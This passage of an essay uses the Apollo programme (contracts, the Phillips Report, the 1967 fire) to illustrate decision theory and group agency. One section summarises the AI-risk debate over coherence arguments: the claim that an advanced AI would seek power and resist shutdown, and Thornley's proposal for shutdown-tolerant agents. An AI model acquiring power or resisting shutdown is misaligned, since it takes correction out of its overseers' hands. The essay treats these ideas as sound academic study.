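Two robotic projects that prepared for Apollo seem at first to make a stronger case for incentives. Surveyor landed on the Moon and tested its soil, and Lunar Orbiter photographed possible landing sites. *Unmanned Space Project Management*, a study of how NASA ran the two, gives these figures for the spacecraft contracts:

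| | Surveyor | Lunar Orbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Hughes Aircraft | Boeing |
| Type of fee | Fixed until the day before the first launch | Incentive from the start |
| Cost first agreed | $67 million | $84 million |
| Final cost | $365 million | $144 million |
| Growth | 5.4 times | 1.7 times |

Most of the difference probably has other causes. As *Unmanned Space Project Management* explains, Surveyor began three years earlier, when few people at Hughes or at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had managed anything so complicated. NASA wanted a spacecraft that could carry any combination of about 30 scientific experiments, most of which kept changing, and it planned to launch Surveyor on a rocket that did not yet work. Hughes reorganised the project about every six months. Lunar Orbiter had one main purpose and, where possible, used equipment that had already flown. Its managers had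 also learned from Surveyor's mistakes.

The starting figures are also hard to compare. Levine mentions that Boeing's bid for Lunar Orbiter was the highest of five, so NASA may have begun with a more realistic price, which would make later cost growth look smaller. Boeing's two largest subcontractors, Eastman Kodak and RCA, refused incentive contracts as too risky, so much of the work was done for fixed fees. Boeing's managers credited the company's determination to succeed in its first spaceflight project more than the incentive fee.

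Surveyor's late change of contract did help Hughes and the laboratory agree, for the first time in several years, on what the contract covered and what it had cost. To write the new terms, they had to spend about a year updating their records. Managers on both sides thought the bonuses then improved Hughes's work. But NASA later came to believe that companies cared less about fees than about surviving and keeping a place in a growing market. Incentive contracts fell from 68 per cent of its spending on outside research and development in 1968 to 46 per cent in 1970.

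If companies cared most about future work, NASA's strongest threat was to give that work to someone else. To use the threat well, NASA's leaders needed to know which companies were failing.

### The Phillips Report

In late 1965 Mueller asked Phillips to find out why North American was behind schedule and over budget on the Apollo spacecraft and the Saturn V's second stage. Phillips took a team to the company for two weeks. NASA's *Phillips Report* reproduces the team's findings and the letters that Phillips and Mueller sent to Lee Atwood, North American's president, on 19 December.

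The team found that the estimated cost of the first ten second stages had more than tripled, even though NASA had cut the amount of hardware. Engineers had rescheduled one important test article five times, for a total delay of more than a year. Government inspectors were finding many faults that the company's own inspectors had missed. The team thought the division responsible could do the work better with fewer people. Webb had made a similar complaint about McDonnell and Boeing three years earlier.

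Information was also being lost inside North American. Each department wrote its own schedule and budget, and the programme managers directly controlled less than half of the people working for them. The company had no effective way to compare its progress with its plans because, as the team put it, "Plans are changed to reflect performance." A manager who looked only at the latest plan could think late work was on time.

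Phillips told Atwood that he could find no real basis for confidence in North American's future performance. Mueller was harsher. He wrote that the company had spent four and a half years and more than half a billion dollars on the second stage without once firing it with its flight systems working. He had "absolutely no confidence" that the company would meet its commitments, and he urged Atwood to move out senior people who were not contributing.

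Mueller's letter helps to show where this message weakened on its way up to Webb. It probably lost little between Phillips and Mueller, who understood the problem at least as well as Phillips did, so most of the weakening must have come after it reached Mueller. According to Lambright, Mueller did not want his superiors to interfere, and he believed he had dealt with North American during the following months. Seamans had become Webb's deputy after Dryden's death but was still general manager, and he was so busy that he depended on Mueller for information. Webb could remain ignorant without anyone lying, as long as Mueller thought the problem was under control and was his to solve.

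This was another case of hidden information, this time inside NASA. Mueller was in the same position with Webb as North American was with Mueller. He knew more about the work than his superior did, and he had a reason to withhold some of what he knew.

### The fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch at Kennedy Space Center when fire broke out in their spacecraft. They could not open the hatch in time, and all three died. The cabin contained pure oxygen and a lot of material that burned easily in it. *Chariots for Apollo* reports that 1,500 people, most of them from industry and universities, supported the investigation, but that they might never identify exactly what started the fire. Lambright considers an exposed wire the most likely cause.

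According to Lambright, a company that gave NASA technical support had warned Joseph Shea, who by then managed the spacecraft in Houston, about the risk of fire, and NASA did not act on the warning. Unlike the Phillips Report, this warning reached the person who could have done something about it, so better communication would have helped only if it had also persuaded Shea.

Another precaution failed at the bottom of the organisation. On 20 January, a week before the fire, North American's engineers issued an order to inspect the foam in parts of the spacecraft and to coat its silicone rubber to meet flammability rules. Apollo Explorer reports that investigators found nobody had carried out the order or entered it in the spacecraft's records, on which configuration control depended. They thought the untreated material might have helped the fire spread.

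Experience had also made people too confident. In a Senate hearing that NASA has published, the astronaut Frank Borman said that NASA had more than 3,000 hours of experience testing in pure oxygen. Because there had been no spark during those hours, the engineers had learned very little about what would happen if there was one. "I am afraid that we overlooked the potential hazard," Borman told the senators.

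The fire might still have happened if Webb had read the Phillips Report. The report was mainly about schedules, costs and management, and had little direct bearing on the fire, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. But it also criticised North American's workmanship and inspections, and investigators later blamed both the company and NASA for carelessness and poor engineering. Webb might have demanded closer inspections, but he would not have learned from the main findings that he should have the flammable material taken out of a cabin full of oxygen.

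### A second channel

A chain of managers can easily lose a warning. Suppose, using probabilities invented for illustration, that a warning has to pass through three people, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of passing it on clearly. The warning then has about a 51 per cent chance of reaching the top. Adding a second, independent route that works half the time raises that chance to about 76 per cent.

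- The chain delivers the warning: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51
- Both the chain and the second channel fail: (1 − 0.51) × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.24
- At least one of them delivers the warning: 1 − 0.24 = 0.76

Even an unreliable second channel raises the chance of success from 51 to 76 per cent. To match that by improving the chain alone, NASA would have had to make each of the three people about 91 per cent reliable.

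The calculation assumes that the channels are independent. If the second messenger gets all his information from Mueller's office, he will usually miss whatever that office has decided not to mention. A manager is also less likely to pass on bad news about his own work than about someone else's, so the most important warnings may be the least likely to get through the chain.

Webb used personal consultants, whom he called "scouts", as a second channel for information. Lambright describes how they travelled round NASA, its contractors and the universities to give him early news of problems. They were probably the five "roving" executives Webb had described to Kennedy in 1962, each of whom had earned 100,000 dollars a year in business. Since they reported directly to Webb, they had no project or budget of their own to protect. In his foreword to Levine, Webb wrote that reliable feedback had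 to travel in both directions, so that senior officials knew what was affecting the people below them and those people knew what was expected of them.

Even so, the scouts did not alert Webb to the Phillips Report. A few people could not look into everything thousands of contractors did, and even a good scout had to ask the right question of someone willing to answer.

### The repairs

After the fire, Webb was angry with Seamans and Mueller, and he began to supervise Apollo much more closely. George Low took over management of the spacecraft from Shea. Webb brought in Harold Finger to work alongside Seamans, and moved the official who handled Mueller's budget into his own office. He made North American replace the head of its space work and told Atwood to take more personal responsibility for Apollo. Seamans left NASA at the beginning of 1968, after his relations with Webb deteriorated.

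Engineers redesigned the spacecraft with a new hatch, fireproof materials and a different cabin atmosphere, and made the spacesuits almost fireproof. They better separated and protected the flammable materials they could not avoid. The investigators had also recommended burning a full-scale model of the new cabin to see how a fire would spread. This would give NASA evidence that its 3,000 hours of testing had not provided.

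NASA also gave more people outside the project a reason to look for faults. *Chariots for Apollo* describes new boards for flammability, materials and crew safety, whose members did not run the work they were checking. Webb hired Boeing to supervise how North American's spacecraft and rocket stage fitted together with other companies' work. Boeing competed with North American, so it had little reason to hide North American's mistakes. The companies' different goals, which had made it hard for NASA to control their costs, here made it easier to get an honest inspection.

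Webb himself did not pass on everything he knew. When Congress asked about the Phillips Report, he answered evasively because he feared that some members wanted to take control of the programme. Many members had already seen leaked copies. He eventually showed them the report in a closed session, and NASA promised to tell Congress about problems sooner. Mueller had kept North American's troubles to himself for much the same reason, to keep the people above him from interfering.

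## Whether the whole programme could have one utility function

Although Apollo's managers hid things from one another, an outsider might still try to describe the programme as a single agent, as economists often describe a household or a firm. The description would need one utility function that predicted what the programme did, whoever made the decision. Mathematicians and economists have worked out when an individual has such a function and when a group can have one.

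### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied agents that choose between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a flight with a 95 per cent chance of landing and a 5 per cent chance of losing the crew. They proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out in *There are no coherence theorems*:

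1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z.
4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another mixture is worse than Y.

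Under the independence axiom, an agent that prefers landing in 1969 to landing in 1971 should still prefer it when Congress might cancel the programme, provided the risk of cancellation is the same either way. The continuity axiom rules out infinite values, so an agent that prefers a landing to staying at home, and staying at home to losing a crew, must accept some risk to the crew for the sake of a landing, even if only one in a billion.

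An observer can use these conditions to measure utilities. The observer assigns a landing the value 1 and the loss of a crew the value 0. If the agent is indifferent between cancelling the flight and launching with a 95 per cent chance of success, cancelling has a utility of 0.95. The observer can then predict that the agent will launch at 97 per cent and cancel at 90.

### Losing money by going in circles

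The usual argument for the conditions is that an agent who violates them can lose something and gain nothing in return. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives a simple case. A diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny to swap his mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts a free swap for onion and another for mushroom. He now has the slice he began with and one penny less. Philosophers call this a money pump, because someone could repeat the trades until the diner had no money left.

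Yudkowsky also explains how avoiding waste leads to consistent prices. A hospital administrator with a fixed budget wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays a million dollars to save one life while refusing to save another for $100,000, he could save more people by moving the money. If he wastes nothing, an observer can find a price per life that separates the options he took from those he refused, even if he never thought of such a price himself. This holds at least when each option is small compared with the budget.

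Organisations can easily waste money in this way, because different people decide what to buy. Suppose one group of Apollo engineers stops removing weight from the spacecraft when the next kilogram would cost $1,000, while another group pays $5,000 a kilogram to lighten the Saturn V's third stage. A kilogram saved in either place helps the rocket about equally. Removing one more kilogram from the spacecraft and one fewer from the stage would save about $4,000, but nobody would know this without comparing the two groups' work.

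### Voting on the route to the Moon

A group can also have circular preferences when none of its members do. NASA's leaders did not choose their route to the Moon by majority vote, but suppose that three groups had voted and ranked the routes like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft engineers | Lunar orbit rendezvous | Earth orbit rendezvous | Direct ascent |
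| Rocket engineers | Earth orbit rendezvous | Direct ascent | Lunar orbit rendezvous |
| Science advisers | Direct ascent | Lunar orbit rendezvous | Earth orbit rendezvous |

Two of the three groups prefer lunar orbit to Earth orbit, two prefer Earth orbit to direct ascent, and two prefer direct ascent to lunar orbit. If NASA started with lunar orbit and followed the majority each time, it would spend money redesigning the mission for direct ascent, then for Earth orbit, then for lunar orbit again. It could stop this by holding only two votes, but whoever set their order could then choose the winner. Someone who wanted direct ascent would first have the groups vote between the two kinds of rendezvous, so that lunar orbit would win and then lose to direct ascent.

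Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule cannot remove every problem of this kind. His theorem covers rules that turn the members' rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings the members have.
- If every member prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the members rank those two.
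- No member is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

For example, the groups could give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. With the rankings in the table, each route gets three points. Suppose the science advisers then decide that lunar orbit is better than direct ascent, but still put Earth orbit last. Lunar orbit rises to four points and Earth orbit stays at three. Together, the groups now prefer lunar orbit to Earth orbit instead of ranking them equally, although nobody has changed their mind about those two.

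Arrow's theorem does not imply that any actual group has cyclic preferences. Majority votes are transitive if, for example, the options lie along one scale, such as cost, and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal. In June 1962 the heads of NASA's centres all agreed on a route, so their choice raised no such problem.

### Adding up utilities

A rule that uses only rankings treats a mild preference in the same way as a conviction that the other plan will kill the crew. John Harsanyi avoided this in 1955 by using utilities. He assumed that every member of a group, and the group itself, meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that they all agree on the probabilities. As Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) explain in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, if the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

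Group utility = w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂ + … (plus a constant that makes no difference)

The proof relies on averages. If every member is indifferent between two plans, the group must be too, so its utility depends only on the members' utilities. A coin toss between two plans gives each member the average of that member's utilities for the two plans, and it must likewise give the group the average of the group's utilities for them. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities has this property for every possible mixture of plans.

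Suppose Kennedy and Webb had valued two budgets as follows:

| Budget | Kennedy | Webb |
|---|---|---|
| Everything for the landing | 10 | 4 |
| The landing and other science | 7 | 8 |

With equal weights, the total is 14 for spending everything on the landing and 15 for keeping the science, so the pair would keep the science. They would spend everything on the landing if Kennedy's weight were more than a third larger than Webb's. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, but they have to be the same in every decision, so someone who inferred the weights from one year's budget could use them to predict the next year's. If the weights depend on who attends the meeting, the group does not have a utility function of this kind.

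The theorem has led to long arguments about fairness, as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) notes. Peter Diamond's well-known objection from 1967 can be applied to choosing a site for a new NASA centre. If two regions would benefit equally and have equal weights, the group must be indifferent between giving the centre to one of them outright and tossing a coin. Many people would think the coin toss fairer. But a group that prefers the coin toss to both certain outcomes violates independence, so no utility function over the outcomes can describe it.

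### When people disagree about the odds

Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to agree on the probabilities, and in 1962 NASA and Wiesner's panel disagreed about how risky rendezvous was. Suppose that under some plan, party A gains one unit of utility if rendezvous works and loses one if it fails. Party B, which hopes to sell a larger rocket, loses one if rendezvous works and gains one if it fails. A thinks rendezvous has an 80 per cent chance of working, and B thinks it has a 20 per cent chance. Without the plan, both get zero.

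- A expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6
- B expects 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6
- A group that weights them equally and uses a single probability p expects (2p − 1) + (1 − 2p) = 0

Both parties want the plan, but the group is indifferent whatever probability it uses. Unequal weights can fix this case. For example, the group favours the plan if A counts double and p is 0.6. But the group will then misjudge other plans.

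Suppose the group gives A some weight but uses a probability of 0.5 that rendezvous works. Under another plan, A gains one unit if rendezvous works and loses two if it fails, while B gets a tiny benefit either way. A expects to gain 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so both parties favour the plan. The group calculates A's expected gain as 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and rejects it. To rule out every case like this, the group has to use A's probability of 0.8. But if B has any weight, the group must use B's probability of 0.2 for the same reason. It cannot use both, so it has to give one party no weight.

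Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility result of this kind in 1979. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved one for agents whose probabilities and utilities both come from their preferences. If the group must prefer whatever all its members prefer, it can only copy the preferences of one member, the dictator. If it must also take a member's side when everyone else is indifferent, even copying the dictator fails, because the dictator may be indifferent when someone else is not. Mongin points out that this impossibility does not arise when members have identical probabilities or identical utilities, and that the results need technical assumptions. Roughly, it must be possible for plans to affect each member separately, as the second plan in the example did.

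Gilboa and colleagues think the mistake is to insist that a group follow every unanimous choice. They imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and losing at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is better than five in six. The two men cannot both be right, and their agreement is no reason for anyone else to want a duel. Gilboa and colleagues call this spurious unanimity. If the group has to follow its members only on choices where they agree about the odds, it can have one utility function and one set of probabilities, each a weighted combination of the members' own. In the rendezvous example, the group could use a probability of 0.5 and ignore both parties' support for the plan.

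A group that averages its members' probabilities can get different results depending on whether it averages before or after they learn something new. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, adds the possibility that the second gentleman has a better weapon. The two men's average probabilities are 0.5 that the first is stronger, 0.1 that the second is stronger, and 0.4 that the second has the better weapon. They then both learn that the weapons are equal. If the group updates these averages in the standard way, the probability that the first man is stronger rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.83. If each man updates first and the group then takes the average, it is 0.72. In Dietrich's example this difference decides whether the group favours the duel, so the group may be unable to stick to a plan, and someone could exploit it with a series of bets.

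Dietrich solves this by multiplying the probabilities, taking a root and rescaling the results to add up to one. The group then gets the same probabilities whether it learns new information before or after combining them. He proves that, under mild conditions, a group can be fully rational only if it combines probabilities this way and adds up utilities as Harsanyi did.

So a group whose members disagree about the odds can have one utility function, but only by sometimes overruling all of them. This would be hard to sustain in a coalition such as Apollo's, where Congress could withhold the money. NASA could more easily reduce the disagreement. At Shea's meetings, people from Houston and Huntsville could find out whether they were relying on different estimates.

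### Giving more weight to whoever was right

People who disagree about the odds can also bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

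A robot that maximised a sum with fixed weights could not do this. With equal weights it would halve the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. If Alice's weight were more than twice Bob's, she would get the whole cake whatever its colour. Critch and Russell check the remaining cases and find that no fixed weights give both people 27.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had already worked out the general rule. He considers joint policies that are efficient, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. Such a policy judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and changes their weights as events unfold:

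New weight is proportional to starting weight × the probability that the party gave to what has happened

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives a docking a 0.8 probability of success while B gives it 0.2. If the docking succeeds, A's weight becomes four times B's. After a second success it is 16 times B's, assuming neither party has changed its probability. The formula is like the usual rule for updating beliefs, but here the party that predicted better gains influence over what the group tries to achieve.

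In one sense an efficient policy still maximises a single expected utility. It acts like an agent who thinks there is an even chance that the world works as A believes and only A's wishes count, and an even chance that both are true of B. This agent values the original rendezvous plan at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 and accepts it, as both parties want. But its values are mixed up with its beliefs, so when it learns that docking works, it starts to care more about A. Critch acknowledges that people often regard this kind of mixing as a mistake. To predict such an agent, an observer would need to know both parties' beliefs as well as their aims.

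Apollo's managers sometimes lost influence after events proved them wrong. After the fire, for example, Webb trusted Seamans and Mueller less and supervised the programme himself. But nobody had agreed in advance, as part of an efficient bargain, that managers would lose influence when they were wrong, and influence also shifted for reasons unrelated to predictions, such as Kennedy's assassination.

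Critch's rule would be hard to apply deliberately. As Critch notes, each party must expect to do better under the agreement than by walking away, and may gain by misrepresenting its beliefs. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) cites a proof by Bahel and Sprumont that if a rule respects unanimity and never rewards lying about beliefs or tastes, then in each possible state of the world it must let a single person decide. The losers also have to keep to the deal after their bets have failed, when they have the most to gain by breaking it. A president and Congress would find it hard to promise this because they reconsider the budget every year.

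### A committee in which everyone has a veto

All these results assume that the group can compare any two options. In 1962, Robert Aumann dropped that assumption and showed that a utility function could still assign a higher number to whichever option the agent preferred. But a higher number no longer implied a preference, because the agent might be unable to compare the two options.

Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, someone chooses between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make her choose it. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has what he calls a preferential gap.

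A committee that can act only with everyone's consent has gaps like this. Suppose the directors at Houston and Huntsville must both approve any change to a basic plan, and value two changes as follows:

| Plan | Houston | Huntsville |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 0 | 0 |
| More test flights | 2 | 1 |
| A stronger rocket | 1 | 2 |

If someone proposes more test flights first, both directors accept, and Houston then vetoes replacing the flights with a stronger rocket. If someone proposes the rocket first, both accept it, and Huntsville then vetoes replacing it with the flights. The result depends on the order of the proposals. The committee also doesn't treat the two plans as equally good. If the test flights became slightly better for both centres, worth 2.1 to Houston and 1.1 to Huntsville, Huntsville would still refuse to give up the rocket for them. So no single utility function over the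 plans describes the committee.

Nobody can drain this committee of money, because each director accepts a change only if it leaves his centre no worse off after paying for it. A series of such changes cannot return the committee to an earlier plan with less money than before. Senator Kerr's space committee, with its rule of unanimity, worked similarly.

Letting a group decline to judge between two options does not fully solve the problem of differing beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) requires such a group to follow its members when they all agree, and never to rank one option at least as high as another unless at least one member does. The group can then respect everyone's preferences only if all the members hold the same single set of probabilities.

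### Must a capable agent be coherent?

The veto committee became important in a dispute among AI risk researchers. Many of them had argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would maximise expected utility, and would therefore tend to acquire power and resist being shut down. This argument is weaker if a system can have gaps in its preferences without losing anything.

Yudkowsky's essay argues for coherence. He describes a large family of theorems with the same broad conclusion, that an agent must act as if it has consistent probabilities and utilities to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated when another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he thinks a machine much more intelligent than people may look coherent to them because they would be unable to see its mistakes.

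John Wentworth, another researcher, then pointed out an exception. A market of traders who each maximise utility may leave nobody an easy profit, yet the market as a whole has no utility function. Its behaviour depends partly on how wealth has come to be distributed among the traders, who will not give their money away to change that distribution. He concluded, as he recounts in *Why Not Subagents?*, that any system that has incomplete preferences and cannot be exploited can be seen as a market or committee of subagents, each with its own utility function.

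Thornley's more basic objection was that none of the theorems people had cited proved what Yudkowsky and others needed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes the four conditions and does not involve exploitation. Arguments about sure losses from bets constrain an agent's probabilities, but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps are real arguments, but they rely on assumptions about how the agent will behave.

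In the money pump against incomplete preferences, an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, and cannot compare either of them with B. It trades A for B, then B for A−, and ends up with something worse than it started with. Thornley replies that the agent didn't have to make the second trade, because it can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Since it has no preference between B and A−, it can follow this rule without going against its preferences. He proves that this always works for an agent that has transitive strict preferences, can reason ahead and knows which trades it will be offered.

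In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley went on to propose training AI agents to have incomplete preferences of this kind, so that they remain useful but do not resist being shut down.

The proposal led Wentworth to write up an argument against his own earlier view, with David Lorell. In *Why Not Subagents?* the two men share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. These are three of their options:

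| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom with the option of changing to anchovy, or anchovy with the option of changing to pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they end up with mushroom or anchovy, and John's expected utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they agree beforehand to give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and John's expected utility is 2 and David's is 2.5. Both do better because anchovy is as likely as before and pepperoni has replaced mushroom.

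Giving up both vetoes would hurt David if the second situation were three times as likely as the first. They could then agree that David gives up his veto at random, one time in three. The chance of anchovy would again stay the same, and each man would expect to gain 0.25. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents have a reason to keep making such contracts until together they act like a single agent with one utility function.

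This conclusion is consistent with Thornley's proof because they rest on different assumptions. Thornley's agent knows which trades are coming, while John and David face random offers and gain by agreeing beforehand how to respond. Real organisations are usually closer to John and David's situation. Webb and McNamara, for example, compromised over Gemini, which settled a question on which they might otherwise have blocked each other, and people in Apollo made many such deals.

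But they could not make enough such deals to give the whole programme complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument assumes the subagents have the same beliefs about which offers will come, though they suggest that bets or insurance might help when beliefs differ. The argument also assumes that the subagents look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and it may need contracts that allow for new information. In Apollo, some parties also had no way to bind their successors, as when Kennedy could not commit Nixon to fly the last three missions.

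### Utility functions over whole histories

You can give any system a utility function by assigning a value of 1 to the complete history of what it does and 0 to every other history. The diner who paid a penny to go in a circle then maximised his utility, because his function gives the highest value to the history in which he did that. Apollo also had such a function, and so did ELDO, whose rocket kept failing.

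A function like this can't be used to predict anything, because nobody can write it down until the history is over. It becomes useful only if the observer limits what the utilities can depend on. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) does this by considering only values that depend on the state of the world at some final time. If the diner cares only about which slice and how much money he has at the end, paying to swap slices until he gets his original one back is a mistake.

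Some critics, including the AI researcher Rohin Shah, have argued that coherence does not imply that an AI will pursue goals in any worrying way. Grace (2021) disagrees in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She says coherence arguments give a reason to expect agents to move towards pursuing goals more consistently, though they do not prove that every advanced agent will. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that systems that are already at least slightly goal-directed face some pressure to become more so. Only observing real systems can settle how strong this pressure is. An organisation whose parts pay different prices for the same kilogram has a reason to correct the difference, but it can do so only after noticing it.

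An observer could test whether Apollo had one utility function by assuming that utility depended only on the date of the first landing, the number of deaths and the cost. NASA should then have been willing to pay about the same for a month's progress towards the landing in any part of the programme, and should not have paid for speed that did not bring the landing closer. But it paid Boeing and Douglas bonuses for delivering rocket stages early, then put those stages into storage.

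Choices depend on beliefs as well as utilities, so this is not decisive. NASA said it had expected the late second stage to catch up, in which case the bonuses could have been worth paying. Or perhaps NASA also valued the companies' goodwill, which the observer left out. If the observer can change the beliefs he attributes to NASA or add another aim after every surprise, his description will fit any decision. To test it, he must fix the beliefs and aims before he looks at the next decision.

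A much narrower function, which counts only whether astronauts land and return safely before 1970, predicts several important decisions. When NASA's leaders chose lunar orbit rendezvous, flew the first Saturn V with all its stages working and sent Apollo 8 to the Moon, they took the option they thought gave them a better chance of meeting the deadline. The function does little to predict how Webb would divide the rest of NASA's budget, and it can't predict the decision to cancel the last three missions, because Apollo 11 had landed and returned by then.

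## When a distributed system counts as an agent

People treat their friends as agents without knowing their complete utility functions, because a few goals and beliefs are enough to predict much of what a friend will do. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests of whether the same is true of a system with many parts. Apollo passes some of these tests more easily than others.

### Predicting the whole or its parts

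*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. A cook who expects a pot to boil dry relies on physics. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven relies on its design, and needn't know whether it runs on a battery or a spring. Someone who expects a chess computer to leave a knight alone, because taking it would lose a rook, treats the computer as a rational agent. Dennett calls this last method the intentional stance. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

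If treating a system as an agent yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, Dennett thinks the system really has beliefs. His later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), adds that this holds "whatever its innards", so it would not matter that Apollo consisted of thousands of firms. But the method is also useful for very simple things. Dennett applies it to clams and thermostats, and an electrician once told him that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground. A more informative test for an organisation is whether treating the whole as an agent predicts its behaviour better than treating each part as a separate agent.

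Apollo's largest decisions were easier to predict by treating the program as a single agent with a goal than by examining its parts. In early 1967, a Soviet analyst might have known some engineering and known that the Americans wanted to land men on the Moon and bring them back before 1970. From this, he could have predicted that they would redesign the spacecraft after the Apollo 1 fire and carry on, and that when the lander fell behind schedule in 1968, they would look for a useful flight to make without it. He would have found it much harder to reach these predictions by studying the separate aims of Congress, Houston and North American.

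The method does worse at predicting what Apollo would overlook. Dennett's rule is to credit a system with all the relevant truths that its experience has made available. He admits that this slightly overestimates what people know, because they forget things, but it overestimates what Apollo knew by far more. A test crew had documented the fault in the lander's radar connection before the first landing, and Phillips had reported North American's failings, so a rational agent with Apollo's experience would have known about both. Yet nobody corrected the radar fault, and Webb did not hear of the report. An analyst would have needed to know who talked to whom to predict these oversights.

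### Why a group sometimes overrules its majority

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think that some groups are agents in their own right, distinct from their members. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues for this from a problem that legal scholars noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose that three managers had to decide whether to send Apollo 8 to the Moon, and agreed to do so only if both the rocket and the spacecraft were ready:

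| Manager | Is the rocket ready? | Is the spacecraft ready? | Should it go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another. The group believes that both vehicles are ready, that it should fly if both are ready, and that it should not fly.

Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group that settles every question by majority vote cannot guarantee that its answers will be consistent. To be consistent, these managers must overrule the majority on at least one question. They can vote only on the two vehicles and accept that the answers commit them to flying, or they can decide not to fly and reverse their answer about one of the vehicles.

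Better voting rules cannot remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can always give a group complete and consistent judgements if it accepts any consistent views from the members and treats all members and all questions alike. The theorem resembles Arrow's, but concerns judgements instead of rankings. A group could avoid contradictions by requiring unanimity, but Pettit points out that it would then leave many urgent questions undecided.

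A group can also contradict itself over several months without noticing. Pettit imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to spend more on everything else. NASA could have made the same mistake in 1962. Suppose a third of its officials wanted to keep the budget fixed and speed up the landing, another third wanted to keep the budget fixed and protect the science programmes, and the rest wanted to speed up the landing and protect science. Each of the three policies would have had a two-thirds majority, but together they would have required spending the same 400 million dollars twice. Webb avoided this by refusing to speed up the landing.

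Pettit argues that any group with a purpose has to keep its judgements consistent, because otherwise its actions will work against one another and nobody will trust it. It cannot abandon its earlier decisions every time they conflict with a new judgement, so some of them must bind it. The group may then reach a conclusion that all its members reject. In Pettit's example, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. Two of them think the danger is serious, two think the protection would work, and two think they could bear the loss. But each worker rejects a different claim, so all three oppose giving up the rise. If the company follows the majority on each claim, it gives up the rise anyway.

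For Pettit, this shows that a group's judgements can be more than a summary of its members' judgements. He accepts that such a group is an unusual agent, since it has no senses or memory of its own and forms views only on matters related to its purpose. *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), a critical notice of List and Pettit's book *Group Agency*, explains that this view of group judgement became central to the book.

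NASA's human spaceflight organisation worked much like one of Pettit's groups. Under configuration control, everyone had to follow an approved design until a board agreed to change it. The wider coalition had no similar rule. In 1963 Kennedy offered to share the landing with the Soviet Union. Many members of Congress had voted to fund the landing in order to beat the Soviets, but no board could make him withdraw the offer.

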